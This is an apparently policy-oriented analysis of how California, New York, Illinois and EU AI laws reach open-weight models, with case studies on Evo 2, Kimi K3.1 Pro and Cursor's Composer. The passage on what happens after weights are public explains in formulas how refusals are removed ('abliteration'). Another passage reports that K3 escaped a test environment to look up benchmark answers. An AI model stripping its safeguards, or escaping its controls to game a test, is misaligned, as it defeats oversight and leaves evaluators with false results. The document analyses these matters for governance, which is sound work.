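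Leaving data out of training is an imperfect safeguard when the weights are open, because other people can train the model further. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) cites an experiment in which some of its contributors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. The model then predicted related sequences better than the original had. This shows that further training can weaken the safeguard, but not that the resulting model is dangerous, since predicting sequences better is much easier than designing a working pathogen.

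Few other developers take even this precaution. Villalobos and Atanasov compiled Epoch AI's data on more than 360 biology models and found in 2025 that fewer than 3% had any safeguards. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the most capable models tended to have more safeguards and many of the rest are small tools for narrow tasks.

### Lower thresholds, data controls and DNA screening

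Restoring the 10^23 threshold would be the simplest change, and it would cover Evo 2. It would miss the open version of ESM3. It would also miss many specialised tools, because the largest models that predict particular properties of proteins, such as AlphaFold, use about a tenth as much compute as the largest protein language models, according to Epoch AI. Fewer than half of the models in Epoch AI's biology data have a compute estimate, so outsiders would struggle to check who was complying.

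If the states lowered only the compute threshold, Arc would still be below the revenue threshold. Assuming Evo 2 counted as a foundation model, Arc would then owe only the light duties, which don't include testing for biological risks. A useful rule for biology would need its own definition and its own duty to test, with no revenue threshold.

A second proposal, made in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, is to sort pathogen data into tiers by risk, so that the most sensitive could be restricted while the rest stays open. Evo 2 and ESM3 both performed worse on viruses after their developers removed viral data, which suggests that data controls would limit what models can do. The controls would have little effect on most biologists, because viruses account for only about 2% of the entries in UniProtKB, a major protein database, and known pathogens for even fewer.

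Data controls would hinder researchers who study dangerous viruses to make vaccines and treatments, and who need models that work well on those viruses. The controls also can't recall data that thousands of laboratories already hold, so they would work best on new measurements. Benjamin Trump and colleagues warn that large collections of genomes from unregulated organisms may also add to models' dangerous abilities, in which case a short list of forbidden pathogens would be too narrow.

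DNA-order screening works at a later stage, when laboratories order custom DNA. Most buy it from specialist companies, which can compare each order with known hazards and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer designed the sequence with Evo 2, with a successor the laws don't cover, or by hand, so they need no compute threshold or definition of a general-purpose model. They also place no duties on the model's developer.

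Benjamin Trump and colleagues call screening a concrete starting point because it is close to a physical bottleneck. They also cite experiments by Wittmann and colleagues (2025) showing that AI protein-design tools can make screening harder, and that screening software improves when its makers get early warning. A screening law would work better if developers had to test new biology models and share the results before release. Thirty days may be too short, since Benjamin Trump and colleagues expect biological assessments to take weeks or months.

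### The cost to science

The strongest argument for leaving models like Evo 2 unregulated is that scientists use them widely. Evo 2 had more than 100,000 downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face by March 2026, and one group used it to build a tool for studying how genomes fold that needs 500 times less time and memory. Epoch AI's survey found that the vast majority of biology models were free to download. The developers of biology models include university groups with no compliance staff.

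Hopkins replies that European rules would put the strictest duties only on the most powerful models, and that the AI Act's research exemption protects academic work. But that exemption covers only models developed solely for scientific research. Nvidia advertises Evo 2 as ready for commercial use, so Arc might not qualify.

Restricting access to the weights would probably hinder science more than requiring tests would. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) tries to detect hazardous genes in samples containing DNA from many organisms. It trains simple classifiers on the 4,096 numbers that a smaller version of Evo 2 computes internally for each DNA letter, which is possible because researchers have the weights. A service that returned only finished sequences would have prevented this defensive work, but a duty to test the model before release would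 not have.

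## Kimi K3.1 Pro: a foreign developer that gives its model away

Like the Arc Institute, the Beijing company Moonshot AI left hazardous material out of a model's training because it planned to publish the weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a general-purpose chatbot and coding model, on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks so that the release wouldn't extend what freely available models can do.

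Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts with its own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and Kimi K3, the predecessor from July, had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than K3, which was already useful to an attacker. When UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on a simulated company network, it completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack.

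Moonshot judged K3.1 Pro against existing open models. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, whose weights were already public, scored 85.7% on the same test, so K3.1 Pro gave hackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. If every open developer stayed below the best existing open model, the limit would never rise, but one developer that ignored the rule would raise it for all the others.

### Where K3.1 Pro probably falls

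K3.1 Pro's training compute isn't publicly known, but K3's size narrows it down. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the new model as K3 with substantially more reinforcement learning. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, like DeepSeek-V3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them on each token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The usual formula then gives the amount of training data at which K3 would have crossed each threshold:

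10^25 / (6 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

10^26 / (6 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for V3 in 2024 and 45 trillion for V4.1-Flash in 2026. With 45 trillion tokens, K3's pre-training would have taken about 2.8 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning also counts, but it would have needed more than two and a half times as much compute as pre-training to bring the total to 10^26. For Grok 4, xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

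Moonshot also has less compute than its American rivals. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) quotes its president, Yutong Zhang: "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute." The White House accuses Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, so the company may have more compute than Zhang's remark suggests. The most likely total for training compute is still between the European and American thresholds.

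| Training compute | California, New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^25 | No duties | Copyright policy and summary of training data; also technical documentation and a European representative if the licence isn't open enough |
| Between 10^25 and 10^26 | No duties | Systemic-risk duties, documentation and a European representative |
| Above 10^26, revenue up to $500 million | Basic transparency report and incident reports, without fines | Same as the row above |
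| Above 10^26, revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, risk assessments and fines | Same as the row above |

Only the California and EU laws were in force when Moonshot released the model.

Moonshot's revenue was well below the American threshold. For an October 2026 release, the SB 53 threshold applies to revenue in 2025. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, its current subscription income projected over a year, passed $100 million only in March 2026, according to LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, a Chinese report on the company's plan to list its shares in Hong Kong. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the June figure at $300 million.

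Projected yearly income is well above the gross revenue that the statutes count. LatePost reports that MiniMax, another Chinese developer, earned $117 million in the first half of 2026, and that by August its projected yearly income was above $800 million. Moonshot would have needed roughly $70 million a month in the second half of 2026 to finish the year above $500 million, compared with $25 million in June. That is possible, since Zhang reported that K3 had multiplied income from business customers, but Moonshot also had to stop taking new subscribers for a while because it was short of computing power.

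Investors valued Moonshot at $35 billion after its July funding round. A test based on the previous year's sales can therefore miss a fast-growing developer for a year or more after it has become rich. The statutes also count the revenue of any affiliate that controls a developer, but Alibaba probably doesn't control Moonshot. It disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of the company, and several funding rounds have since diluted that stake.

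### Which developers the laws reach

California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) covers any person who has trained a frontier model, wherever that person is, and Illinois's SB 315 has no location requirement either. But courts in both states presume that legislators mean to regulate only conduct inside the state unless the text clearly shows otherwise. A court would probably ask whether Moonshot had made the model available to Californians. Since "deploying" includes letting others copy a model, an ordinary public release would qualify.

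New York's law, by contrast, requires the model to have some link to the state. The developer of a closed model might avoid the law by refusing customers in New York, but the requirement hardly limits the law's reach over an open-weight model, since somebody in New York will download the model and run it there.

The AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and its recitals list direct downloads as one way to do so. A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before release. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers the Commission's questions. Providers of openly licensed models are also exempt from appointing a representative, unless the models pose systemic risk.

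Moonshot may not qualify for the open-source exemptions even if K3.1 Pro's training compute was below 10^25 operations. The licence for K3, reproduced on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, requires a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over any 12 months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model does not qualify for the exemptions if its licence requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. If K3.1 Pro has the same terms, Moonshot needs a European representative regardless of training compute.

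If the total is above 10^25, a rule that Out-Law describes also required Moonshot to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it would.

A developer can also try to stay out of Europe. Tencent, another Chinese company, excludes the EU from the licence of its Hunyuan models. According to the guidelines, if a developer clearly rules out European use and another company builds the model into a product for the European market anyway, the second company becomes the provider and takes on the duties. The EU can then hold a company within its reach responsible, though that company may know nothing about how the developer trained the model.

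### Whether an American court could hear the case

Crowell & Moring reads the state laws as binding any developer whose models people in the state can use. The wording supports this, but to enforce them a state also needs a court with power over the developer. Constitutional due process allows a state's courts to judge a developer from outside the state only if it has deliberately dealt with the state and the case relates to those dealings.

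Moonshot sells subscriptions and paid access to its models, and several San Francisco companies use Kimi. Fortune reports that the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for some of its simpler work. If DoorDash buys access from Moonshot, the contract is a strong link to California. Moonshot also doesn't have to single out Californians to have such a link. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states let a Californian sue the Canadian company Shopify over its handling of his data, even though Shopify treated Californians like everyone else.

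Publishing weights gives a state's courts a weaker basis for jurisdiction. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts couldn't hear an injured worker's claim against an English manufacturer. The company had sold its machines through an American distributor and one had ended up in New Jersey, but it had never aimed its business at that state. A developer that uploads a file and sells nothing looks more like McIntyre than like Shopify, so developers that give everything away may be the hardest to sue. New York has an additional argument for jurisdiction because Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, has its headquarters there.

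The second constitutional objection is that California is regulating what a company does in Beijing. Under the Dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, courts read the Constitution's Commerce Clause as a limit on state laws that burden trade across state borders. MultiState suggests that New York's law could be protected from such a challenge by its geographic clause, which California's law lacks.

California's position is nevertheless fairly good. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states. A state can therefore set conditions for goods sold to its residents even if producers elsewhere have to change their methods. SB 53 requires less than the pork law, mostly documents, and treats Californian and Chinese developers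 alike.

The law is more vulnerable to a challenge based on foreign policy than to one based on trade between states. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down another California disclosure law, which made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Second World War, because it interfered with the president's diplomacy. If the United States reached an agreement with China about AI models, a Chinese developer could argue that California's requirements interfered with it.

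### Collecting a fine from Beijing

If Moonshot trained a successor with more than 10^26 operations, passed $500 million in revenue and published no safety framework, California's attorney general would first have to deliver the lawsuit to the company. China accepts foreign court papers only through its Ministry of Justice, under a treaty that covers civil and commercial matters, and a Chinese official could reasonably doubt that the treaty covers a state's claim for a penalty.

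The treaty also lets a country refuse papers that it considers a threat to its sovereignty or security. China did so when Missouri sued the Chinese government and several Chinese institutions over the Covid-19 pandemic. Missouri won a default judgment of about $24 billion in 2025, then had to look for Chinese-owned property in the United States to seize. A judge can allow other ways of serving the papers, such as email, so a determined attorney general could probably get as far as a default judgment too.

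Collecting a fine would be harder. Courts generally don't enforce other governments' fines, and California's statute on foreign judgments excludes fines and penalties. A listing in Hong Kong would make Moonshot's revenue public but wouldn't help with collection, since Hong Kong's courts follow the same rule. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* reports that Moonshot has unwound its original structure, which had an overseas holding company, after Chinese regulators made new rules. Moonshot therefore probably has less property abroad than it used to.

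A state's best way to collect a penalty from Moonshot may be to go after money that American companies owe it. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, citing Reuters, reports that Moonshot wants up to 30% of the revenue in some of its agreements with companies that host K3. A state with a valid judgment can order companies that owe the debtor money to pay the state instead. But California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Moonshot would have earned in about 29 hours at its June rate.

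European fines are larger. The maximum for a company of Moonshot's size would be the fixed amount of €15 million, about a twentieth of its yearly income at June's rate. The Commission can contact Moonshot through its EU representative, but the Act fines the provider, so the Commission couldn't collect from a representative that holds none of Moonshot's money. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit with these powers had 36 staff when the powers took effect in August 2026.

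Alibaba is a useful comparison because it has the same home government as Kimi's developer but very different finances. Its revenue is above $100 billion a year, it runs data centres in California, Virginia and Frankfurt, and its shares trade in New York. If Alibaba trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would immediately become a large frontier developer, and officials could collect penalties from it much as they could from Google.

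But Epoch AI estimated that training Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10^25 operations, and there is no reliable public figure for any later Alibaba model. On that estimate, Qwen3-Max falls below the compute threshold in the three states' laws, so Alibaba has no obligations under them for that model. Moonshot probably has none for K3.1 Pro for the same reason. A developer's money and American property make it answerable only after it has crossed the threshold.

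### After the weights are public

A developer that runs its own model can add a filter, close an abusive account or switch the model off. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't do any of this to downloaded copies. A recall order under the AI Act could remove K3.1 Pro's files from Moonshot's pages, but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the UK's AI Security Institute, which warns that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

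Whoever has the weights can also remove the model's habit of refusing dangerous requests, and one popular method needs no further training. A user runs the model on a few hundred harmful requests and a few hundred harmless ones, records the numbers that a middle layer produces each time, and takes the difference between the two averages:

r = average on harmful requests − average on harmless requests

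In many models this difference, r, is roughly the signal to refuse. The user scales it to length 1 and removes it from each weight matrix W that writes to the model's internal state:

W_new = W − r rᵀ W

The edited layers can no longer produce that signal, so the model stops refusing but keeps most of its other abilities. Users call the result an "abliterated" model. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, reports in its July issue on a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails left on open-weight models treated this way.

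Leaving material out of training should be harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because the attacker has to add the missing knowledge. That takes suitable data and enough computing power to train a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters. In Moonshot's case this gives little protection, because the model kept so much ability anyway.

Publishing a model's weights also removes much of the developer's duty to report incidents under the state laws. Theft of the weights no longer matters when anybody can download them. The clause on deception covers a model that gets around its own developer's controls, and those controls are absent when someone else runs the model on their own server. Deaths and large-scale damage would still count, but the deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, and a developer that can't see how people use its model may learn of it from the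 news. In August, K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin. Even if K3 had been a frontier model, Moonshot would probably have had nothing to report, because nobody was hurt and any controls belonged to whoever ran the test.

### The case for publishing weights

Open weights let outsiders check a company's claims about its model. With K3.1 Pro's weights, researchers can examine the model's internals, test it without permission and repeat Moonshot's measurements of its hacking ability. Companies can run the model on their own machines without sending data to Beijing. Defenders can also use it to find flaws in their own software, a task that a closed service might refuse because the request looks like an attack.

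The American coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, Fortune reports. In July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed an open letter supporting open models and opposing premature restrictions by Congress, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Several signatories sell chips or cloud services to people who run open models, so their interest is partly commercial.

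K3.1 Pro is only partly open. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that a developer can publish a model's weights and still keep its training data and history secret. Because of that secrecy, outsiders have to guess whether K3.1 Pro crossed the European threshold.

A stronger argument against strict rules is that they may bind only some developers. California can require OpenAI to test an open model before release, but perhaps not Moonshot. A demanding rule could lead the developers it binds to stop publishing weights, and users would then turn to models from developers that officials can't regulate. Weaker safeguards on Chinese models would make that shift bad for safety as well as for American industry.

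The argument is weaker against a duty to disclose. Moonshot published the model's hacking scores, including the unflattering comparison with K3, without any state asking for them, and its announcement contained part of what a risk assessment would. A duty to disclose such information wouldn't have stopped the release.

### Bans and agreements

The simplest penalty a state can impose without going to court is to stop buying from the developer. After DeepSeek's models became popular in early 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia barred its app from government devices. Such bans protect official data and cost the developer some sales, but they don't stop criminals from using K3.1 Pro. Federal law can also limit a state's freedom to refuse to buy from a company. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts rule against buying from companies that did business with Burma, because it clashed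 with federal sanctions.

A national ban would go further. Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek* reported that U.S. officials discussed restrictions on Kimi K3 and DeepSeek in July but had not yet decided anything. They were partly motivated by the accusation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model, which is a complaint about copying more than about catastrophic risk. If American cloud companies could no longer offer Kimi, law-abiding customers would switch to another model, but people with bad intentions would download the weights and run them where no American company could see what they were doing.

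China's government could bind Moonshot before it publishes a model, and already has rules for public chatbots. The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so within the US only the federal government could negotiate with Beijing over dangerous abilities in open models. The EU could negotiate separately. Washington and Beijing have reason to distrust each other, especially while Washington restricts chip exports and accuses Chinese companies of theft. But neither government gains when a criminal gang uses a free model to attack hospitals.

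An agreement on published models would be easier to verify than most arms control agreements, since either government could download the weights and run the tests itself. But the tests have to come before publication, and Moonshot has recently left little time for them. It offered K3 through its own service on 16 July and published the weights ten days later, and it promised K3.1 Pro's weights within 12 days of release. UK AISI and CAISI reported on K3 before its weights came out, but they could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot was hosting the model. A modest agreement could give them a month and full access to test a model before its weights are published.

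### Duties on hosts

American and European courts can reach the companies that store and run open models, and K3.1 Pro's size makes it hard to use without those companies. K3's files total 1.56 terabytes, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*. A good gaming computer has perhaps a fiftieth of that in graphics memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has enough memory, but most people would rent one or pay to use a copy that someone else runs.

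Moonshot already sets conditions for companies that host K3, for its own purposes. Interconnected calls the $20 million limit in K3's licence "comically low" and expects it to cover almost every cloud platform that resells models. Moonshot therefore has contracts with most of the companies that sell K3, or grounds to demand them. The licence's only safety-related condition is that users must obey the law. The three states put no duties on these companies, because hosting a model doesn't count as training one.

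Companies that sell answers from a model see the prompts, so a law could require them to add safeguards that the developer left out and to report serious misuse. It could require companies that only rent out servers to verify their customers' identities and keep records for investigators.

A law could require repositories such as Hugging Face to ask for test results before they list a very capable model. This would delay Americans trying to download the model by only minutes, because the same files would be on Alibaba's repository, ModelScope, but it would give honest developers a reason to run the tests. An American repository could also object that publishing weights is speech protected by the First Amendment. That argument would be weaker for a company that runs a model for paying customers.

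One public test could serve every host, so a small cloud company wouldn't have to pay for its own. If CAISI found that K3.1 Pro would help with exploits, all the companies selling access could apply the same filter. A revenue threshold would be a mistake, because an attacker could choose a host too small to be covered. Even without a threshold, the duty wouldn't cover hosts in countries that don't impose it, attackers who run the model on their own servers, or smaller models that are trained on K3.1 Pro's answers and can run on an ordinary computer.

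## Cursor's Composer: companies that build agents on other companies' models

Publishing a model's weights also lets other companies train it further and sell the result. Lawyers call such a company a downstream modifier. A well-known example is Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In March 2026 it released its own coding model, Composer 2. Users soon spotted references to Kimi in the model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), and the company confirmed that it had built Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from Kimi and the rest from Cursor's own training.

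In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

### What Cursor added to Kimi

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of training. Cursor first continued Kimi's pre-training on a large data set of mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in copies of the environment customers use, where the model can read and edit files, run commands and search the web. The finished model scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, two public coding benchmarks, and Cursor calls these results comparable to the state of the art. During reinforcement learning, the model's best result from several attempts improved along with its average, which suggests that it learned to solve problems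 it couldn't solve before, as well as becoming more reliable on those it could.

The size of the base model gives a rough compute total. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the forerunner of K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026), and the model uses 32 billion parameters on each token:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

This leaves out whatever training turned K2 into K2.5. Epoch AI estimates K2.5's total at 5.8 × 10^24 operations. If the base model supplied a quarter of Composer 2's total, Composer 2 took between 1.2 × 10^25 and 2.3 × 10^25 operations, of which Cursor performed between 9 × 10^24 and 1.7 × 10^25. Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on the same Kimi weights, in May. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share of that model's compute at 85%, which implies a total of 2.0 × 10^25 to 3.9 × 10^25 operations. Outsiders can't check these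 shares because, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor hasn't disclosed its additional training data.

All of these totals are below 10^26, so neither Composer model is a frontier model under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. Cursor's revenue would matter only for a larger model. The job site Simplify reports that Cursor's annualised revenue had passed $1 billion when investors valued the company at $29.3 billion. A fast-growing company's annualised revenue is well above its revenue for the past year, so Cursor's gross revenue for 2025 could have been above or below $500 million.

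SpaceX's purchase of Anysphere made that uncertainty irrelevant. Anysphere became a wholly owned subsidiary on 14 August, according to Nordqvist's *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (2026). The statutes count the revenue of affiliates, and PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) puts SpaceX's 2025 revenue at $16 billion.

Cursor may already have crossed the compute threshold with a later model. In June it announced one with more than 1.5 trillion parameters, pre-trained on over 100,000 chips, according to 机器之心's Chinese-language report *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026). If those chips are as fast as H100s, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A longer run would make Cursor a large frontier developer that has to publish a safety framework, but it would still have no obligations under the state laws for Composer 2.5.

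### Two readings of the state definition

The state laws leave open whether a company becomes a frontier developer when it fine-tunes an open-weight model that someone else trained with more than 10^26 operations. Composer's base model was too small to raise this question.

In AGORA's copy of the California law, the definition of a frontier model counts the original training run plus any later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If the original run counts no matter who performed it, anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model has also trained one, and must publish a transparency report when releasing the new model and report any critical safety incidents. The word "preceding" slightly supports this reading, since it can describe a model that another company made.

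On an own-compute reading, each developer counts only the operations it performed. This reading relies on the law's separate definition of a frontier developer, which requires that "the person has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the frontier-model threshold. If another company's training run counted, these words would add almost nothing, and courts generally avoid interpretations that make part of a statute redundant. The legislature also said it didn't want to burden smaller companies behind the frontier. The cumulative reading would bind a student who spent $50 fine-tuning a very large open model and put the result online.

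The own-compute reading is stronger, though no court appears to have ruled on it. Supporters of the cumulative reading can answer that the developer definition refers back to the frontier-model definition, which includes the original training run. New York and Illinois copied California's definitions closely, so the same arguments probably apply there.

Under the own-compute reading, two unrelated companies could produce a frontier model that nobody has to report on. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The finished model has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold, but neither company performed enough of them to be a frontier developer. California's Department of Technology could recommend clearer wording in its yearly review of the definitions.

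Even under the cumulative reading, Cursor wouldn't have had to reveal which model it built Composer on, because the basic transparency report doesn't have to name the model a developer started from.

### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's guide, notes that the Act doesn't say who is responsible after someone modifies a general-purpose model, or which modifications create a new one. The European Commission tried to settle this in its July 2025 guidelines, under which a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

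The trigger is 10^24 operations for a base model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, and 3.3 × 10^25 for one trained with 10^26. On a model that uses as many parameters per token as Kimi K2.5, 10^24 operations is about five trillion tokens of further training. An ordinary fine-tune on a billion tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, roughly 5,000 times less than that trigger.

The Commission made the trigger relative because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one. It admits that few modifications reach the trigger today, but expects more to reach it as modifiers use more compute.

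A developer that starts from existing weights must include the compute used to train them when it checks whether its model is above 10^25 operations. The table shows how the rules treat six modifications. It assumes that the larger base model took just over 10^26 operations to train and that the EU's presumption of systemic risk still applies to that model.

| Base model | Compute added | Total | States, cumulative reading | States, own-compute reading | EU guidelines |
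|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | 10^22 | 3.01 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not a provider |
| 3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Provider with basic duties |
| 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Provider; systemic risk presumed |
| 10^26 | 10^22 | 10^26 | Frontier developer | Not covered | Not a provider |
| 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 | Frontier developer | Not covered | Provider; systemic risk presumed |
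| 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Provider; systemic risk presumed |

Composer 2 resembles the case in the third row. Cursor added about three times the base model's compute, which is nine times the European trigger, so under the guidelines Cursor appears to be the provider of a new model. The total compute is above 10^25 whichever estimate of the base model's compute is used, so the EU would presume that Composer 2 poses systemic risk, although Kimi K2.5 by itself was below the threshold. Cursor would then have had to notify the Commission and take on the other systemic-risk duties.

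Cursor could contest this in two ways. It could argue that Composer isn't a general-purpose model, since the guidelines exclude models that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks. But the Commission treats code as text, and Cursor's report lists answering questions and writing plans among Composer's uses. Cursor could also try to show that Composer falls short of the most advanced models. That would be awkward because its technical report compared Composer with the state of the art, though only on coding.

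Modifiers often don't know how much compute the original model took to train. If they can't find out or estimate it, the guidelines replace the trigger with a fixed 3.3 × 10^24 operations when the base is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 when it isn't. For the two base models in the table, the fixed triggers are about a tenth and a thirtieth of the ordinary ones. A developer that keeps its training compute secret therefore makes its customers more likely to become providers, which gives them a reason to prefer models with published figures.

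According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a new provider that modified someone else's model has to document only its changes and new training data. If the modified model poses systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the evaluation and incident duties that apply to the strongest models. Someone who fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's service may not count as the modifier, because under the guidelines, control over the weights is an important sign of who modified the model.

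The rule's main weakness is that the amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. Editing a model's weights to remove its refusals and fine-tuning it on a small set of harmful examples both take almost no compute. These changes stay far below the trigger, while months of training on French tax law could exceed it. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that a small modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk, but it hasn't explained when it would do so.

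### Companies that add tools but train nothing

Many agent companies never train a model. They pay for access to one, write its instructions, connect it to other software and decide what it may do without asking for approval. Cursor also does this when its customers choose models from other developers, including Anthropic. A company that does only this is not a frontier developer under either reading of the state definition, and it is usually not a model provider under the EU rules.

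A company that sells an agent for maintaining customers' servers chooses whether the agent can only read error logs or can also change settings, whether a person must approve each command, and which passwords the agent holds. These choices largely determine how much damage a mistake can do. One of the statutory routes to catastrophe is a cyberattack that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. The agent company decides how much oversight there is, but only the model's developer has any duty to assess the risk, and only if it is a large frontier developer.

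The agent company does have a contract with its model supplier. Large developers forbid customers to use their models for weapons or cyberattacks, and can close the account of a customer that does. According to Simplify, Wired reported in September 2026 that OpenAI stopped serving Cursor, a billion-dollar customer, after the SpaceX purchase. OpenAI's reported motive was to avoid Elon Musk, so the episode shows how much power a supplier has, but not that suppliers use it for safety. A supplier sees only the prompts and answers, so it may not know that the agent holds the password to a hospital's network. Users of an open-weight model don't need a supplier's continuing permission.

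European law goes further because it regulates both models and AI systems, the products that companies build around models. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, education, employment and policing. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent staff to oversee the system. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

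Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the Commission's draft guidance from May 2026, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses. A company selling an agent that can "do anything" should therefore either prepare for the full duties or rule out hiring, policing and similar uses in writing. Our server agent would probably not be high-risk, even at a power company, if its only job was to improve performance. The EU's July amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component so that such functions don't automatically count as high-risk.

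The Act also requires agents to identify themselves. In guidelines adopted in July 2026, the Commission expects an agent to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. This helps the people who deal with the agent, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do to a computer network.

CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that the Act is designed around a mostly linear chain from model to system to deployer, but real products often combine several models and services. It says that agents working autonomously across changing tasks are among the developments that make the Act hard to apply. The concept of an intended purpose suits a product with one job, but an agent gets a new purpose with every instruction, and the person giving the instruction may never have read the provider's documents.

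American state rules for companies that use AI mostly concern fairness. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers and applicants. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. These laws cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but not one that can shut off a town's water. Criminal law applies to both, and victims can sue, but usually only after someone has been harmed.

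### Who is best placed to prevent harm

The strongest case is for placing most of the duties on model developers. They have the money and staff to test a model, they know how they trained it, and any safeguard they add to it reaches every product built on it. Regulators can also watch a dozen developers far more easily than thousands of agent companies. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung of the research organisation GovAI accept much of this in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025). They point out that downstream developers are numerous and varied, so regulating them directly could be impractical and discourage innovation. They expect regulators will need to require original developers to reduce the risks of later modification, for example by restricting which modifications customers can make.

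Such restrictions work for a closed model, but not for one like Kimi K2.5, whose developer has given up control of the weights. The Commission's reason for the one-third rule is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change a model's systemic risk, which is also a reason not to rely on that developer. Moonshot could have tested K2.5 thoroughly and still known little about what Composer 2 would be able to do after Cursor's training.

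Another view puts responsibility on whoever gives an agent its access. Suppose the server agent performs 1,000 tasks a day and makes a destructive mistake once in 100,000 tasks. Over a year it makes an average of 3.65 such mistakes, and the chance of at least one is:

1 − e^(−3.65) ≈ 97%

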